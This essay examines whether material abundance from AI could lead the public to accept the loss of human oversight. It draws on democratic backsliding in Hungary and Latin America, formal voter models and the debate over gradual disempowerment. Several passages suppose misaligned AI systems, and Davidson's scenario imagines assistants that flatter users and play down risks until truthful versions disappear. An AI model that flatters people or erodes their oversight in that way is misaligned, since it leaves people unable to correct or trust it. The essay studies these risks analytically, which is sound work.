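# Whether AI-delivered abundance could buy public tolerance for lost human oversight

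## The question and the comparison behind it

Over the past twenty years, several elected leaders have weakened the courts, legislatures, news media and election rules that kept them in check. Many of their voters accepted this, in some places while incomes were rising and in others while the government was handing out pensions, jobs or tax breaks. Artificial intelligence (AI) could put people in a similar position. If AI makes medicine, advice and administration cheap and pays for generous public transfers, people might give up, without much complaint, their control over the AI systems that run the economy and the government. Whether they would is partly a question for political science and partly one for research on how people treat AI today.

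Suppose an American household some years from now gets most of its medical advice from a chatbot. One AI system prepares its tax return and another, at the tax agency, assesses it. Most of its income is a monthly payment that the government funds by taxing AI companies. The family lives better than it did in 2026. But no legislature, court or regulator can find out why the chatbot gives the advice it does, overturn the tax agency system's assessments in a way that changes later ones, or shut either system down without cutting off services that millions of people need. The family does nothing about this, whether or not it knows or minds.

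Parts of this household's situation are already real. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found in June that 29 per cent of US adults use AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17 per cent two years before. In March, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reported that a fifth of those who had used AI this way cited trouble affording or getting medical care as a major reason, and the share was larger among young and poorer people. The service therefore seems to be most valuable to people with few alternatives.

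The tax part is at an earlier stage. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers chatbots whose wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect returns. According to *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration concluded that the agency's data on the chatbots are too unreliable to show whether they work. These are help-desk tools, a long way from a system that assesses returns, and the inspector general did examine them and publicly criticise the agency. The monthly payment is still hypothetical.

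### What people would be losing

Human oversight here means people's practical ability, through institutions, to see what AI systems do, challenge it, and change or stop it. If a law requires an official to sign off every tax assessment, but the official cannot follow the reasoning and has four seconds for each case, the signature gives nobody any practical control. Keeping the power to check and stop AI systems also means that people lose or wait for some of AI's benefits, because approvals are slower, services are more expensive, and human reviewers must be paid.

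*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how humans might lose oversight. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without a sudden takeover by machines or anyone else. The argument starts from the observation that two kinds of pressure keep large social systems serving human interests tolerably well. People apply the first deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The second arises because economies and states cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent for more than a century, so a firm or government that neglects people's needs soon runs short of customers, workers or taxes.

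AI that can do most human work would weaken the second kind of pressure, leaving only the first to rely on. This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that keeps strict human control over its AI systems may lose business to one that does not, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face the same competition from other states. They also note that rules against handing over control tend to sacrifice some value, and that the incentive to get around the rules grows with the amount sacrificed. They argue that this process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. Their forecast is based on incentives, and its weakest assumption is probably that machines will replace human work almost everywhere.

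They distinguish two degrees of the loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of influence over decisions shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that the American economy grows tenfold while household spending doubles. Households can buy twice as much, but their spending falls from 70 per cent of GDP to 14, so producers have less reason to care what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer count on meeting basic needs. AI-run businesses might, for instance, outbid people for land and energy until housing and food are out of reach, even as total output climbs.

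Abundance could make people tolerate the loss of oversight only under relative disempowerment, where they lose influence but still benefit materially. People who are going hungry have received no benefit that could make them content. Relative disempowerment still matters for this harsher condition, because people who have lost most of their influence have few ways to prevent a slide into it.

### What elected leaders have done

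Democratic backsliding is the step-by-step weakening of democratic institutions, usually by an elected government. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) distinguished its varieties and found that open coups had become rarer while executive aggrandizement was common. In executive aggrandizement, elected leaders use legal means to weaken the checks on their power one at a time, so that each change can pass for the will of the voters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, uses the same term for the pattern it sees in numerous countries over the past two decades. An aggrandizer is an elected leader or party that removes checks on its own power in this way.

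Patronage means material benefits that politicians hand out to win or keep political support. The terms on which people receive these benefits matter more than the benefits themselves. In *Clientelism*, Hicken (2011) distinguishes these terms by what a politician asks before paying. The politician may ask whether you are poor or whether you farm, and pay everyone who answers yes, or may ask whether you voted the right way. A benefit is programmatic if it follows fixed public rules, whatever the recipient's politics, and conditional if the giver can withhold it from people who do not give support.

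Hungary under Viktor Orbán had both. In 2010 his party, Fidesz, won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution alone. In *How Viktor Orbán Wins*, Scheppele (2022) writes that Fidesz then amended the constitution twelve times in a year, replaced it after nine days of parliamentary debate, created a media council that could impose ruinous fines, and redrew electoral districts so that it would lead by ten seats if the two sides won equal votes. Before the 2022 election the government paid pensioners an extra month's pension, freed people under 25 from income tax, and froze fuel and food prices.

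It also ran a public-works scheme that employed about 223,000 people by 2016, in jobs that local mayors could give or refuse. In 2014, some of these workers were threatened with dismissal if they did not vote for Fidesz. Corvinus University's *Patronized agents* summarises a working paper by the economist Balázs Reizer and his co-authors, which compared neighbouring places on either side of a boundary. They concluded that the scheme won votes because people feared losing their jobs, not because they liked the programme. Scheppele thinks the election rules helped Orbán more in 2022 than the handouts did. Hungarians therefore received benefits while checks on their government were being lost, but this is weak evidence that the benefits led them to accept the loss.

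### The two situations side by side

AI abundance is the counterpart of those pensions and jobs. It means large material gains from AI that reach the public through cheap services, higher productivity, transfers or ownership stakes.

| | Backsliding with patronage (Hungary) | AI abundance (the household) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the benefit | A ruling party, through the state budget and local mayors | Many companies and public agencies with no common plan |
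| What it is | Pensions, tax breaks, frozen prices, public-works jobs | Medical advice, tax help, cheaper goods, a monthly payment |
| What it is conditional on | For the jobs, a vote for the party; for pensions and tax breaks, nothing political | Nothing political, though tighter oversight might make the benefit smaller or slower |
| What people surrender | Independent media, fair election rules, a constitution that binds the government | The ability to see, challenge, and change or stop the AI systems |
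| How they can regain it | By winning an election, then rewriting the rules | By no single act; it would take new law, people who understand the systems, and perhaps agreement between states |

The two cases are similar in how control is lost, through small and mostly legal steps that can each be defended on their own merits. Formal institutions can also survive the loss. Hungary went on holding elections, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that oversight boards and democratic procedures might remain in place while the people in them struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy.

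The comparison is weak on who provides the benefits. Orbán's party gained from each check it removed and could expect to be held responsible for the results. AI companies have interests too, and some lobby against regulation, but oversight could disappear without any of them wanting it gone and without control passing to a rival whom voters could name.

The row on conditions simplifies both cases. Some of Hungary's benefits were unconditional, and *Programmatic Subsidies and Democratic Backsliding in the EU* (Reiff, Szabó and Pepinsky, 2023) set out to measure how much the unconditional spending before the 2022 election helped Fidesz. A family that votes for a stricter AI law doesn't lose access to its chatbot for voting that way. But if the law passes, oversight may make the service worse, which is a kind of condition even though no patron imposes it. A government could also impose conditions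 directly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government gains economic leverage over its citizens if it becomes the main distributor of AI wealth. It could threaten to withhold the monthly payment much more easily than the medical advice.

The two columns differ most on recovery. In April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out. The opposition party Tisza took 138 of 199 seats, by the near-complete count in Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026), enough to amend the constitution Orbán had rewritten. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) attributed the defeat largely to stagnation, inflation and falling living standards, but warned that Fidesz remained embedded in local networks, institutions and the media. No comparable event exists for AI. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, imagines officials who discover that they do not understand the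 systems behind key services well enough to change them. Such officials might not know what to do next even if they won every election.

### Three things that tolerance can mean

Saying that benefits "buy tolerance" conflates three states of mind, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

People may actively approve of losing oversight. Under President Rafael Correa, Ecuadorians backed an assembly to write a new constitution by 82 per cent and the finished text by 64 per cent. Bermeo records that poverty and inequality fell to an unprecedented degree while he removed checks on his office. But the votes were for a package, so we can't tell from them how many people wanted weaker checks. The AI equivalent is a family that knows nobody can overrule the medical system and prefers it that way, perhaps because it trusts the system more than it trusts a committee.

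Acquiescence, which is weaker, means not resisting a change, whether or not one approves of it. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (Carothers and Hartnett, 2024) studied twelve countries and found some voters who embraced their leader's attacks on institutions, many who overlooked them for the sake of policies they liked, and others whom the government had "bludgeoned, bribed, or manipulated" into going along. These groups are hard to tell apart from outside. Acquiescence can also last for years and end within one campaign. In rural Hungary, according to *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026), opponents of the government kept their faces blank and their opinions within the family. Once they saw how many others felt the same, their votes won districts that most analysts had thought Tisza could not win.

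People may also tolerate a loss because they haven't noticed it. Persuasion's *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding* describes how leaders often pair popular measures with attacks on the press and the courts, and how voters who welcome a new clinic may pay less attention to those attacks. Haggard and Kaufman add in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* that a run of small abuses divides and disorients the opposition. Lost oversight of AI would probably be even harder to notice, since it might involve no new law or dismissed judge, only a growing number of decisions that no human can explain. People who haven't noticed a loss haven't agreed to it in exchange for a benefit. The benefit has distracted them, and they might object as soon as someone explains what they have lost.

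Surveys of what people would accept roughly measure approval. People's behavior when a service is convenient is better evidence of acquiescence. Neither is much use for detecting a loss that people have never heard of.

### Four views and where they part

One view is that AI abundance would lead the public to tolerate the loss of oversight, because prosperity would hide the loss or make it seem a fair trade. A second is that the public would notice and correct course, since people dislike losing control and still have votes, courts and regulators to take it back. A third is that public tolerance isn't needed, because competition would strip people of control whatever they thought, much as governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens. A fourth is that the trade could be good. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing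 under benevolent AI systems.

These views part on five points:

1. **Whether prosperity makes people tolerate weaker democracy at all.** Much of the direct evidence comes from conjoint experiments, survey experiments in which people choose between profiles whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature counts. If voters will not trade democracy for income, the first view loses its main precedent.
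2. **Whether it matters that there is no one to blame.** An aggrandizer gives the opposition a target. Without one, anger might never gather, or people might distrust a faceless system more than they would a familiar politician.
3. **Whether benefits without strings can buy anything.** If Hungarian workfare won votes only through the threat of dismissal, a payment that everyone receives regardless may purchase very little.
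4. **What people accept from AI now.** Present habits and opinions are the only direct evidence about AI, though they come from a time when people can still refuse most of it at small cost.
5. **Whether lost oversight could be regained.** A public that is slow to object can still recover if the way back stays open. If it closes early, even a short period of contentment could be enough to make the loss permanent.

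## The case that abundance would buy tolerance

The view that abundance would buy tolerance doesn't depend on people being greedy or foolish. In its strongest form it needs only a series of reasonable choices in an unlucky order:

1. The benefits of handing work to AI come early, and people can see them. A family knows within months what it has saved on doctors and accountants.
2. The loss of oversight comes later. It is technical and everyone shares it, so no one receives a bill for a regulator that can no longer follow the systems it regulates.
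3. Each step looks worth taking when people judge it by itself. If a tax agency lets software settle simple returns with no human reader, millions of people get faster refunds and a few get wrong ones.
4. Nobody votes on the sum. Agencies, firms and families take thousands of these steps separately, and no ballot paper asks whether people want all of them together.

By the time the total is plain, people rely on the benefits and have little appetite for giving them up.

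Steps can each be worth taking alone but not together. Suppose three offices check the same AI system's decisions, and each independently misses one error in ten. Together they let through one error in a thousand. If one office drops its check, assuming the other two will keep theirs, this rises to one in a hundred, which may be acceptable given the salaries saved. But if all three offices reason this way in the same year, every error gets through.

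There is also some reason to expect the benefits to come first. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified economy in which AI takes over every human task within a fixed period. Wages rise at the start, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would therefore be doing best while they still had the bargaining power to insist on oversight. This is only a sketch, and a different pace of automation could change the order.

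### Growth as a mask

Apparent prosperity might also mask a shift in economic power away from people, according to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect relative disempowerment to come with strong growth. Labour's share of GDP would drift towards zero, but people could still live well on company shares, government transfers or a basic income. AI systems would make more and more of the economy's decisions, and a growing part of its output would go to their own operations, such as vast computing infrastructure. GDP would keep rising because it counts a new data centre just as it counts a new hospital.

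Abundance might hide the loss of human oversight even better in government. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a state with less crime, less petty corruption, more tax revenue and more efficient public services. Politicians still make the decisions in name, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law currently is. The security systems that keep the streets safe can also predict unrest and head it off, so people would owe their safety to the same systems that had taken away protest as a last resort.

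Critics of trading oversight for abundance would find it hard to point to something that had got worse, because the figures that voters and journalists follow, such as growth, crime and waiting times, measure what people receive and not how much they can change. Kulveit and colleagues propose new measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They admit that the task is hard, partly because there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a whole economy or state serves human interests.

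They say only that such figures could act as a mask, and give no evidence on how voters read them. The mask would also depend on continued prosperity. Orbán was defeated in Hungary after living standards had fallen, which suggests that voters who have put up with a great deal can stop doing so when they become worse off.

The idea of a power that keeps people comfortable without tyrannizing them is much older than AI. In *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political philosopher Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that he had first expected despotism in democratic nations to resemble the oppression of the ancient world. He came to fear a gentler kind, an "immense and tutelary power" standing over a crowd of similar and equal people. He called it "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would resemble a parent, except that it would keep its citizens in permanent childhood instead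 of preparing them for adulthood.

This power seldom needs force. It covers society with small, uniform rules that even the most original minds cannot get past, and it weakens people's capacity to act until the nation resembles a herd of timid, hard-working animals with the government as shepherd. Tocqueville thought this servitude could coexist with some of the outward forms of freedom, even in a country where the people were formally sovereign.

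Unlike the citizens in the masking argument, Tocqueville's citizens might not object even if someone showed them what they had lost, because people who no longer run their own affairs can stop wanting to. The Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* applies this fear to AI, which could take over people's everyday affairs one task at a time. It suggests that AI could cause the same decline much faster, and in individuals as well as across society.

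Tocqueville's prediction, though, has a mixed record. Voters in countries with large welfare states and extensive regulation have kept removing governments for decades, so comfort and administration evidently don't produce passivity by themselves. His guardian was also a single government, so citizens at least knew where power was held.

### Voters who know what they are giving up

In two formal models in political economy, voters give up a check even though they understand it and want what it protects. These models therefore don't depend on people failing to see their loss, as the mask does, or no longer caring about it, as Tocqueville's guardian does.

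*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) starts from a puzzle in Latin America, where the public has voted to weaken the checks and balances that are supposed to stop presidents from enriching themselves at its expense. In December 1999, 72 per cent of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that moved legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. In January 2009, 61 per cent of Bolivian voters approved one that significantly increased the powers of Evo Morales.

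The model has a poor majority, a rich minority, a president and a legislator. Politicians care both about their own takings and about the income of the group they come from. Events run in this order:

1. Voters decide in a referendum whether the constitution will contain checks and balances.
2. They elect a president and a legislator. The poor are the majority, so they get politicians from their own group.
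3. Everyone learns whether the rich have managed to organise, which happens with probability p.
4. If the rich have organised, they can offer the politicians bribes in return for less redistribution.
5. The president sets taxes, transfers and politicians' takings. Under checks and balances, the legislator can then strip the president of his takings.

Without checks, the president taxes as heavily as he can, keeps an amount R for himself and gives the rest to the poor. He already has everything he wants, so a bribe big enough to change his policy would cost the rich more than they would gain. With checks, he can keep nothing, and the poor receive all the tax revenue, T. But a president who keeps nothing can be bribed cheaply, so if the rich organise, they pay him to cut off the transfers and the poor lose all of T.

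The poor are therefore comparing a certain loss with a possible one. Without checks they lose R. With checks they lose T with probability p, which is an expected loss of p × T. They vote the checks away if

p × T > R, or equivalently p > R / T.

If the pool is $100 billion and the president would keep $10 billion of it, poor voters give up the checks once the chance that he is bribed exceeds 10 per cent. This threshold applies when politicians care a good deal about money. If they care more about their own group, a bribed president still leaves part of the pool to the poor, and the threshold depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal to him.

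In this model, the president's takings do not grow with the pool, so the threshold falls as society gets richer. If the pool doubles to $200 billion, the threshold halves to 5 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues apply the point to countries rich in natural resources, where governments can easily raise high taxes and voters may find it especially attractive to remove checks. Taxes on very profitable AI companies could have a similar effect. But once the pool is so large that even a bribed president would leave the poor some of it, further growth no longer changes the threshold.

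In an AI version of the model, a committee of human officials could overrule the system that pays the household's monthly transfer. People who believe that lobbyists will capture the committee may prefer to let the system run without it, even if they expect the system's operator to take some of the money. The model also suggests that the quality of human institutions matters. If honest courts catch bribery with probability s, the chance of a bought president falls from p to (1 − s) × p, and voters have less reason to give up the checks. By the same logic, abundance would be least likely to buy tolerance where people trust their human overseers.

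Poor voters in the model can tolerate an unchecked president only because he wants them to have money, an assumption that carries over badly to AI. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if politicians cared only about their own takings, the poor would never want to remove the checks. Nobody can yet offer a comparable assurance about an AI system or the company that owns it. The voters also know R in advance and play only one round, so the president cannot use his freedom to take more the following year. And they vote on the whole package in a referendum, which people handing over control to AI may never get to do.

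The Latin American cases fit the model loosely. In Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia, the presidents campaigned against an "oligarchy" that controlled politicians, and voters had watched earlier reformers backtrack or fail. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the presidents' speeches don't explicitly contain the model's central idea that checks make presidents cheaper to buy. Voters may simply have been angry at the elite.

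A single referendum also leaves out how gradual the process is. In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski ask how small steps can lead to catastrophe when its future victims fail to resist them in time. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024) present a compact version of Luo and Przeworski's model in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*. It has an incumbent, a succession of challengers, and voters who value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad government with a better one.

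In each period the incumbent decides whether to tilt the rules in his favour. Voters see his choice and the quality of the current challenger, then decide whether to keep supporting him. If they stop, he may have to leave. The chance that he can stay anyway starts at zero, rises each time he tilts the rules, and never falls.

An example with invented numbers shows why voters might go along with this. Policies lie on a line, and the voters' loss is the square of the distance between the policy they want and the one they get. They want 0. The incumbent delivers 0.2, a loss of 0.04. A good challenger would deliver 0, and a bad one would deliver −1, a loss of 1. Replacing the incumbent with a bad challenger increases their loss by 0.96 in that period. A perfect government afterward would improve on the incumbent by only 0.04 per period, so it would take 24 such periods to make up for the bad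 one. The voters therefore keep the incumbent, and he tilts the rules again.

Luo and Przeworski call this path "populism", in which citizens "knowingly consent" to the erosion of democracy because they find the incumbent highly appealing. In the other path to backsliding, "polarization", citizens oppose the incumbent no matter how appealing the challenger is, so the incumbent can stay in office only by undermining the rules. Democracy is safe when the competing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

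In the AI version, the incumbent is a set of AI services and the challenger is the human-run alternative. The more the AI outperforms the clinic or tax office it replaced, the less people value being able to go back, and each year of dependence makes going back harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills once they foresee that AI will take over the work, which would also make it harder to return, even if nobody intended that.

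A more serious difference is that the incumbent's position in the model never changes. Voters who lose the power to remove him miss out on better governments, but he gets no worse. An AI service, or the company behind it, might treat people well while they can still leave and worse once they can't, in which case voters who followed the model's reasoning would have given up their power for too little. The challengers also differ, because a good politician may turn up by luck in any period, but a clinic that closed ten years ago is unlikely to reopen on its own.

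These models show that a clear-sighted voter could give up a check on power. Survey experiments are needed to test whether actual voters do so for prosperity.

### An $8,000 bargain

Voters in the models know the odds they face, but people deciding about AI mostly don't. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a household gains $8,000 a year from AI services that run under weak oversight, and would lose that money if it insisted on strict checks. Its cost of oversight is therefore $8,000 a year. But weak oversight also adds a yearly chance q that the household loses $500,000, perhaps because a failure nobody can correct wipes out its savings and home.

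| Yearly chance q | Expected loss per year | Gain minus expected loss | What the household does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2,500 | +$5,500 | Accepts |
| 1% | $5,000 | +$3,000 | Accepts |
| 1.6% | $8,000 | $0 | Could go either way |
| 2% | $10,000 | −$2,000 | Refuses |
| 5% | $25,000 | −$17,000 | Refuses |

The table assumes that the household cares only about averages. A family that dreads ruin would refuse at some point below 1.6 per cent.

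The choice changes between 1 and 2 per cent, and no one can measure q that precisely. Insurers can measure the risk of house fires that precisely because fires mostly strike houses separately. Among 100,000 houses, a 1 per cent risk means roughly 1,000 fires a year and a 2 per cent risk means 2,000, so a year or two of records is enough to tell them apart. The failure of an AI system that everyone relies on could hit all 100,000 households at once. Each year then provides only one observation, and there will probably be no failure to observe for a long time.

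Quiet years provide very little evidence about q. The probability of ten in a row is about 90 per cent if q is 1 per cent and about 82 per cent if q is 2 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two values equally likely should, after a quiet decade, give the lower one only a 53 per cent chance. Most people who had enjoyed a service for ten years without mishap would surely be more confident than that that the risk was low.

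Not knowing q probably makes families more likely to accept, because the $8,000 arrives in their bank account every year while the risk they weigh against it is only an estimate. This doesn't follow logically, since a cautious family could treat the same uncertainty as a reason to refuse. The companies selling the services may have the best data for estimating the risk, and they have an obvious interest in a low figure.

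Even if everyone knew q, their choices could still go wrong, because each household's choice also changes the odds for its neighbours. Suppose a town has 1,000 households, and q rises in proportion to the number that use the weakly overseen services, from zero if none do to 2 per cent if all do. A failure would hit everyone in the town, including people who don't use the services, because it would take down the bank and the hospital.

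When one more household signs up, q rises by 0.002 percentage points. This adds $10 a year to each household's expected loss, or $9,990 in total for the other 999 households. The household signs up because it gains $8,000 a year and bears only $10 of the added loss, and every other household does the same. When everyone has joined, each household gains $8,000 a year but faces an expected loss of $10,000, so it is $2,000 a year worse off than if nobody had joined.

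A household that sees the problem and abstains does even worse, since it gives up the $8,000 and still bears nearly all of the risk. Abstaining may also mean giving up more over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as more of social and cultural life runs through AI, people who stay out will lose more connection and participation, until they can't take part in some of it without AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

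If the town voted on the whole arrangement, all 1,000 households would vote against it. Instead, each household decides separately whether to sign up. Pollution is the same kind of problem, and governments deal with it through rules that bind everyone, but such rules require an estimate of the damage.

Whether the town is wrong to join depends on the numbers. If q reached only 1 per cent with everyone signed up, each household would gain $3,000 overall and the town would be right to join. Every household signs up in both cases. Widespread use of a service is therefore poor evidence that people would accept the bargain as a whole, since they would use it even if they thought the bargain was a bad one.

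### Whether people would notice

A natural reply is that people are harder to lull than this, because the damage from weak oversight may come early and fall harder on some people than others. A faulty tax system, for example, sends wrong demands to particular families, who complain, hire lawyers and call journalists. If such cases come early and often, they give the public a rough idea of q while there is still time to act, and we can no longer argue that the damage stays out of sight.

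Some people have already noticed the loss of human oversight. Minow (2026), in *Reclaiming human freedom in an age of rising authoritarianism and artificial intelligence*, warns that institutions increasingly use AI in medicine, employment, policing, education and government, often without transparency or meaningful human oversight. The warning appeared in a law journal, though, and does not show that the public is alarmed.

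But people can notice a bad decision without noticing that nobody can correct the system behind it. A company that quickly fixes each error that makes the news improves its service and removes the grounds for complaint, but the public gains no control. Good customer service could therefore keep people from ever asking who is in charge.

People may see each step clearly without seeing where the steps lead. Przeworski, in *Subversion by Stealth* (2019), argues that when governments monopolise power by purely constitutional means, opposition can be effective only if citizens look ahead to the cumulative consequences. Looking that far ahead is difficult. Haggard and Kaufman count the gradualness of the abuses among the three main causes of backsliding in the sixteen cases they studied, even though the leaders responsible were on television most nights.

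Governments also have limited attention. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible crises will keep pulling money and expert staff away from slow structural risks, until institutions no longer have people who can challenge an AI system's decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These estimates deserve little weight because they come from the model's equations, not from data on real institutions. The mechanism is more plausible, since anyone who has worked in a public agency has probably seen planners reassigned to an emergency.

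Kulveit and colleagues add that noticing a problem doesn't remove the pressures causing it. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers have reason to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing the state and public opinion.

The reply therefore weakens the masking argument most, because that argument fails if people understand what is happening to them. It weakens the formal models much less, because their voters understood from the start. It also has little effect on the example of the town, where a household that understood the whole problem would still sign up. A public that noticed in time would also need a way to decide on the bargain as a whole, and a human-run alternative that people would be willing to return to.

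## The case that the public would notice and correct course

Sceptics think the public already has ways to accept or reject the whole bargain, since people would keep their votes, courts and property however cheap AI made their lives. If the tax agency's AI system started refusing legitimate deductions and no official could explain why, a household could sue, or vote for a party that promised to fix the system. It could also ask its own AI assistant to check the assessment line by line and draft an appeal, which a family today might have to pay an accountant to do.

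Orbán's opponents in Hungary had fewer ways to challenge him, because his party had already weakened the institutions they needed. No ruler has captured the courts or the media on AI's behalf, so a journalist or judge who looks into the tax system does not face a government determined to protect it.

The public could also correct course without giving up the benefits. The household in the earlier example would lose all of its $8,000 a year if it insisted on strict checks, but a legislature could choose something in between. Suppose a law requires independent audits and a tested way of switching to a backup system. The law costs each household $1,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The household keeps $7,000 and faces an expected loss of $2,500, so it comes out $4,500 ahead. Without the law, it would be $2,000 behind. People who love the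 services could vote for such a law, though nobody knows yet whether checks at this cost would work this well.

Some writers also think that people can hand over many tasks without losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control does not meet that definition. By this standard, the household is not permanently disempowered as long as someone could still change the systems it relies on.

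### Time to repair

The AI researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, sees an advantage in how slowly humans would lose control. If an AI system or a group of people tried to seize power, others might notice the danger too late, and a powerful opponent would fight every attempt to stop it. A gradual loss gives people years to see what is going wrong, and they could use powerful AI to respond. He therefore thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait until the problems appear.

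AI could also help repair the institutions themselves. Krier (2026) expects the most useful work of the coming years to be using AI to improve liberal democracy, the rule of law and the separation of powers. He also warns that formal rules matter more once AI lets anyone pursue their aims easily, because inefficiency has until now given people some accidental protection.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that forecasts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers and include feedback that makes the loss worse but none that slows it. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt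 AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would give them a chance to learn from each other's mistakes.

These examples show that people resist technologies that threaten their livelihoods. AI abundance would remove much of that motive, because generous monthly payments would replace families' lost wages. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he warns against survivorship bias, because societies that have escaped past technological traps may not escape the next one.

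### Misaligned AI or a powerful few

Davidson's main claim is that versions of gradual disempowerment are convincing only if AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users don't want, or if power ends up with a small group of people. He guesses that an outcome where every human loses power even though engineers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

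He starts with money, arguing that if machines do all the work, human wages disappear but people still own the companies and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to these owners. If they do earn wages, competition should push their pay down towards the cost of running them, since companies can quickly make more computing power, leaving the systems little to save. If their pay stays above that cost, governments can tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

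He thinks people would keep their influence over culture for a similar reason. AI may produce most of what they read and watch, but they decide what to pay for. People exploited by AI products will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

As for the state, he points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. These people have selfish reasons to stay in control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose it. He expects a group this small to be able to reach an agreement, especially because its members would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke it.

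This argument is less reassuring for households than for leaders. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people may own much capital, and that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need. A president and five chief executives could then have excellent control of AI while everyone else had none. The public would still have lost human oversight, although it would know who was responsible. One remedy he suggests is for the state to give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the yearly return, so that their income no longer depends on further redistribution.

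Davidson also tried to argue the other side, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his story, about twenty companies in several rival blocs sell AI, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Sellers gradually drop the truthful versions. The few people who still use them try to warn everyone else, who take the warnings as insults. Leaders cannot make a deal because no country will let a rival's AI inspect its systems closely enough to verify that it is keeping its promises. Davidson still thinks changes this large are unlikely, partly because cultures often change radically when older generations die, and in this future those generations would live on. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch.

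### Power on paper

Jan Kulveit and two of his co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* answered Davidson in the comments. Kulveit first questioned the word "misaligned". He considers an AI system aligned in the ordinary sense if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible, and he thinks people could still gradually lose power to such systems. Davidson replied that with AI of that kind he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power, so they disagree about the risk as well as the definition.

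Much of the remaining disagreement is about whom a government's AI would serve. Kulveit thinks that if the systems serve the state in general, officials will end up rubber-stamping their decisions. If they serve particular people, such as the president, he thinks the country is on its way to a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to fight. Davidson asks why officials in the first case wouldn't foresee the problem and change the systems' goals, and why an AI faithful to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

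Davidson's question assumes that officials can still tell what the systems are doing and have time to intervene. Sahoo describes a future in which they can't, where people keep their voting rights and formal authority while automated processes hold the actual power. Similarly, someone can sign a tax assessment without having control over it, and owning property does not give them that control.

Kulveit argues that property would become less secure. Shares provide income only while the state enforces property rights, and transfers from AI taxes depend on the state even more directly. When Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, David Duvenaud answered that people who lose their savings can still live on their wages, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Suppose one household earns $60,000 in wages and $10,000 from shares, and another gets all of its $70,000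 from shares and transfers. A government that seized or froze non-wage income would cut off a seventh of the first household's income and all of the second's, so the second household has more reason to keep quiet.

Duvenaud also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Another commenter replied that such barriers hold back AI systems at least as much as people, so they would concentrate wealth among well-placed humans. That reply supports Davidson's claim about who would end up with power, but it doesn't show that the household would be any better off.

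David Krueger objects that Davidson examines the economy, culture and the state one at a time, when losses in each can cause losses in the others. Krueger worries most that people will come to think it is good to hand AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. If voters believed this, owning most of the wealth wouldn't help them, because they would use it to speed up the handover. Davidson wondered why the three domains, which start out healthy, wouldn't instead keep one another healthy. Krueger thinks feedback can run in either direction. Davidson eventually accepted that competition could push people into handing control to misaligned AI, but he thought this described the danger better than losses spreading from one domain to another.

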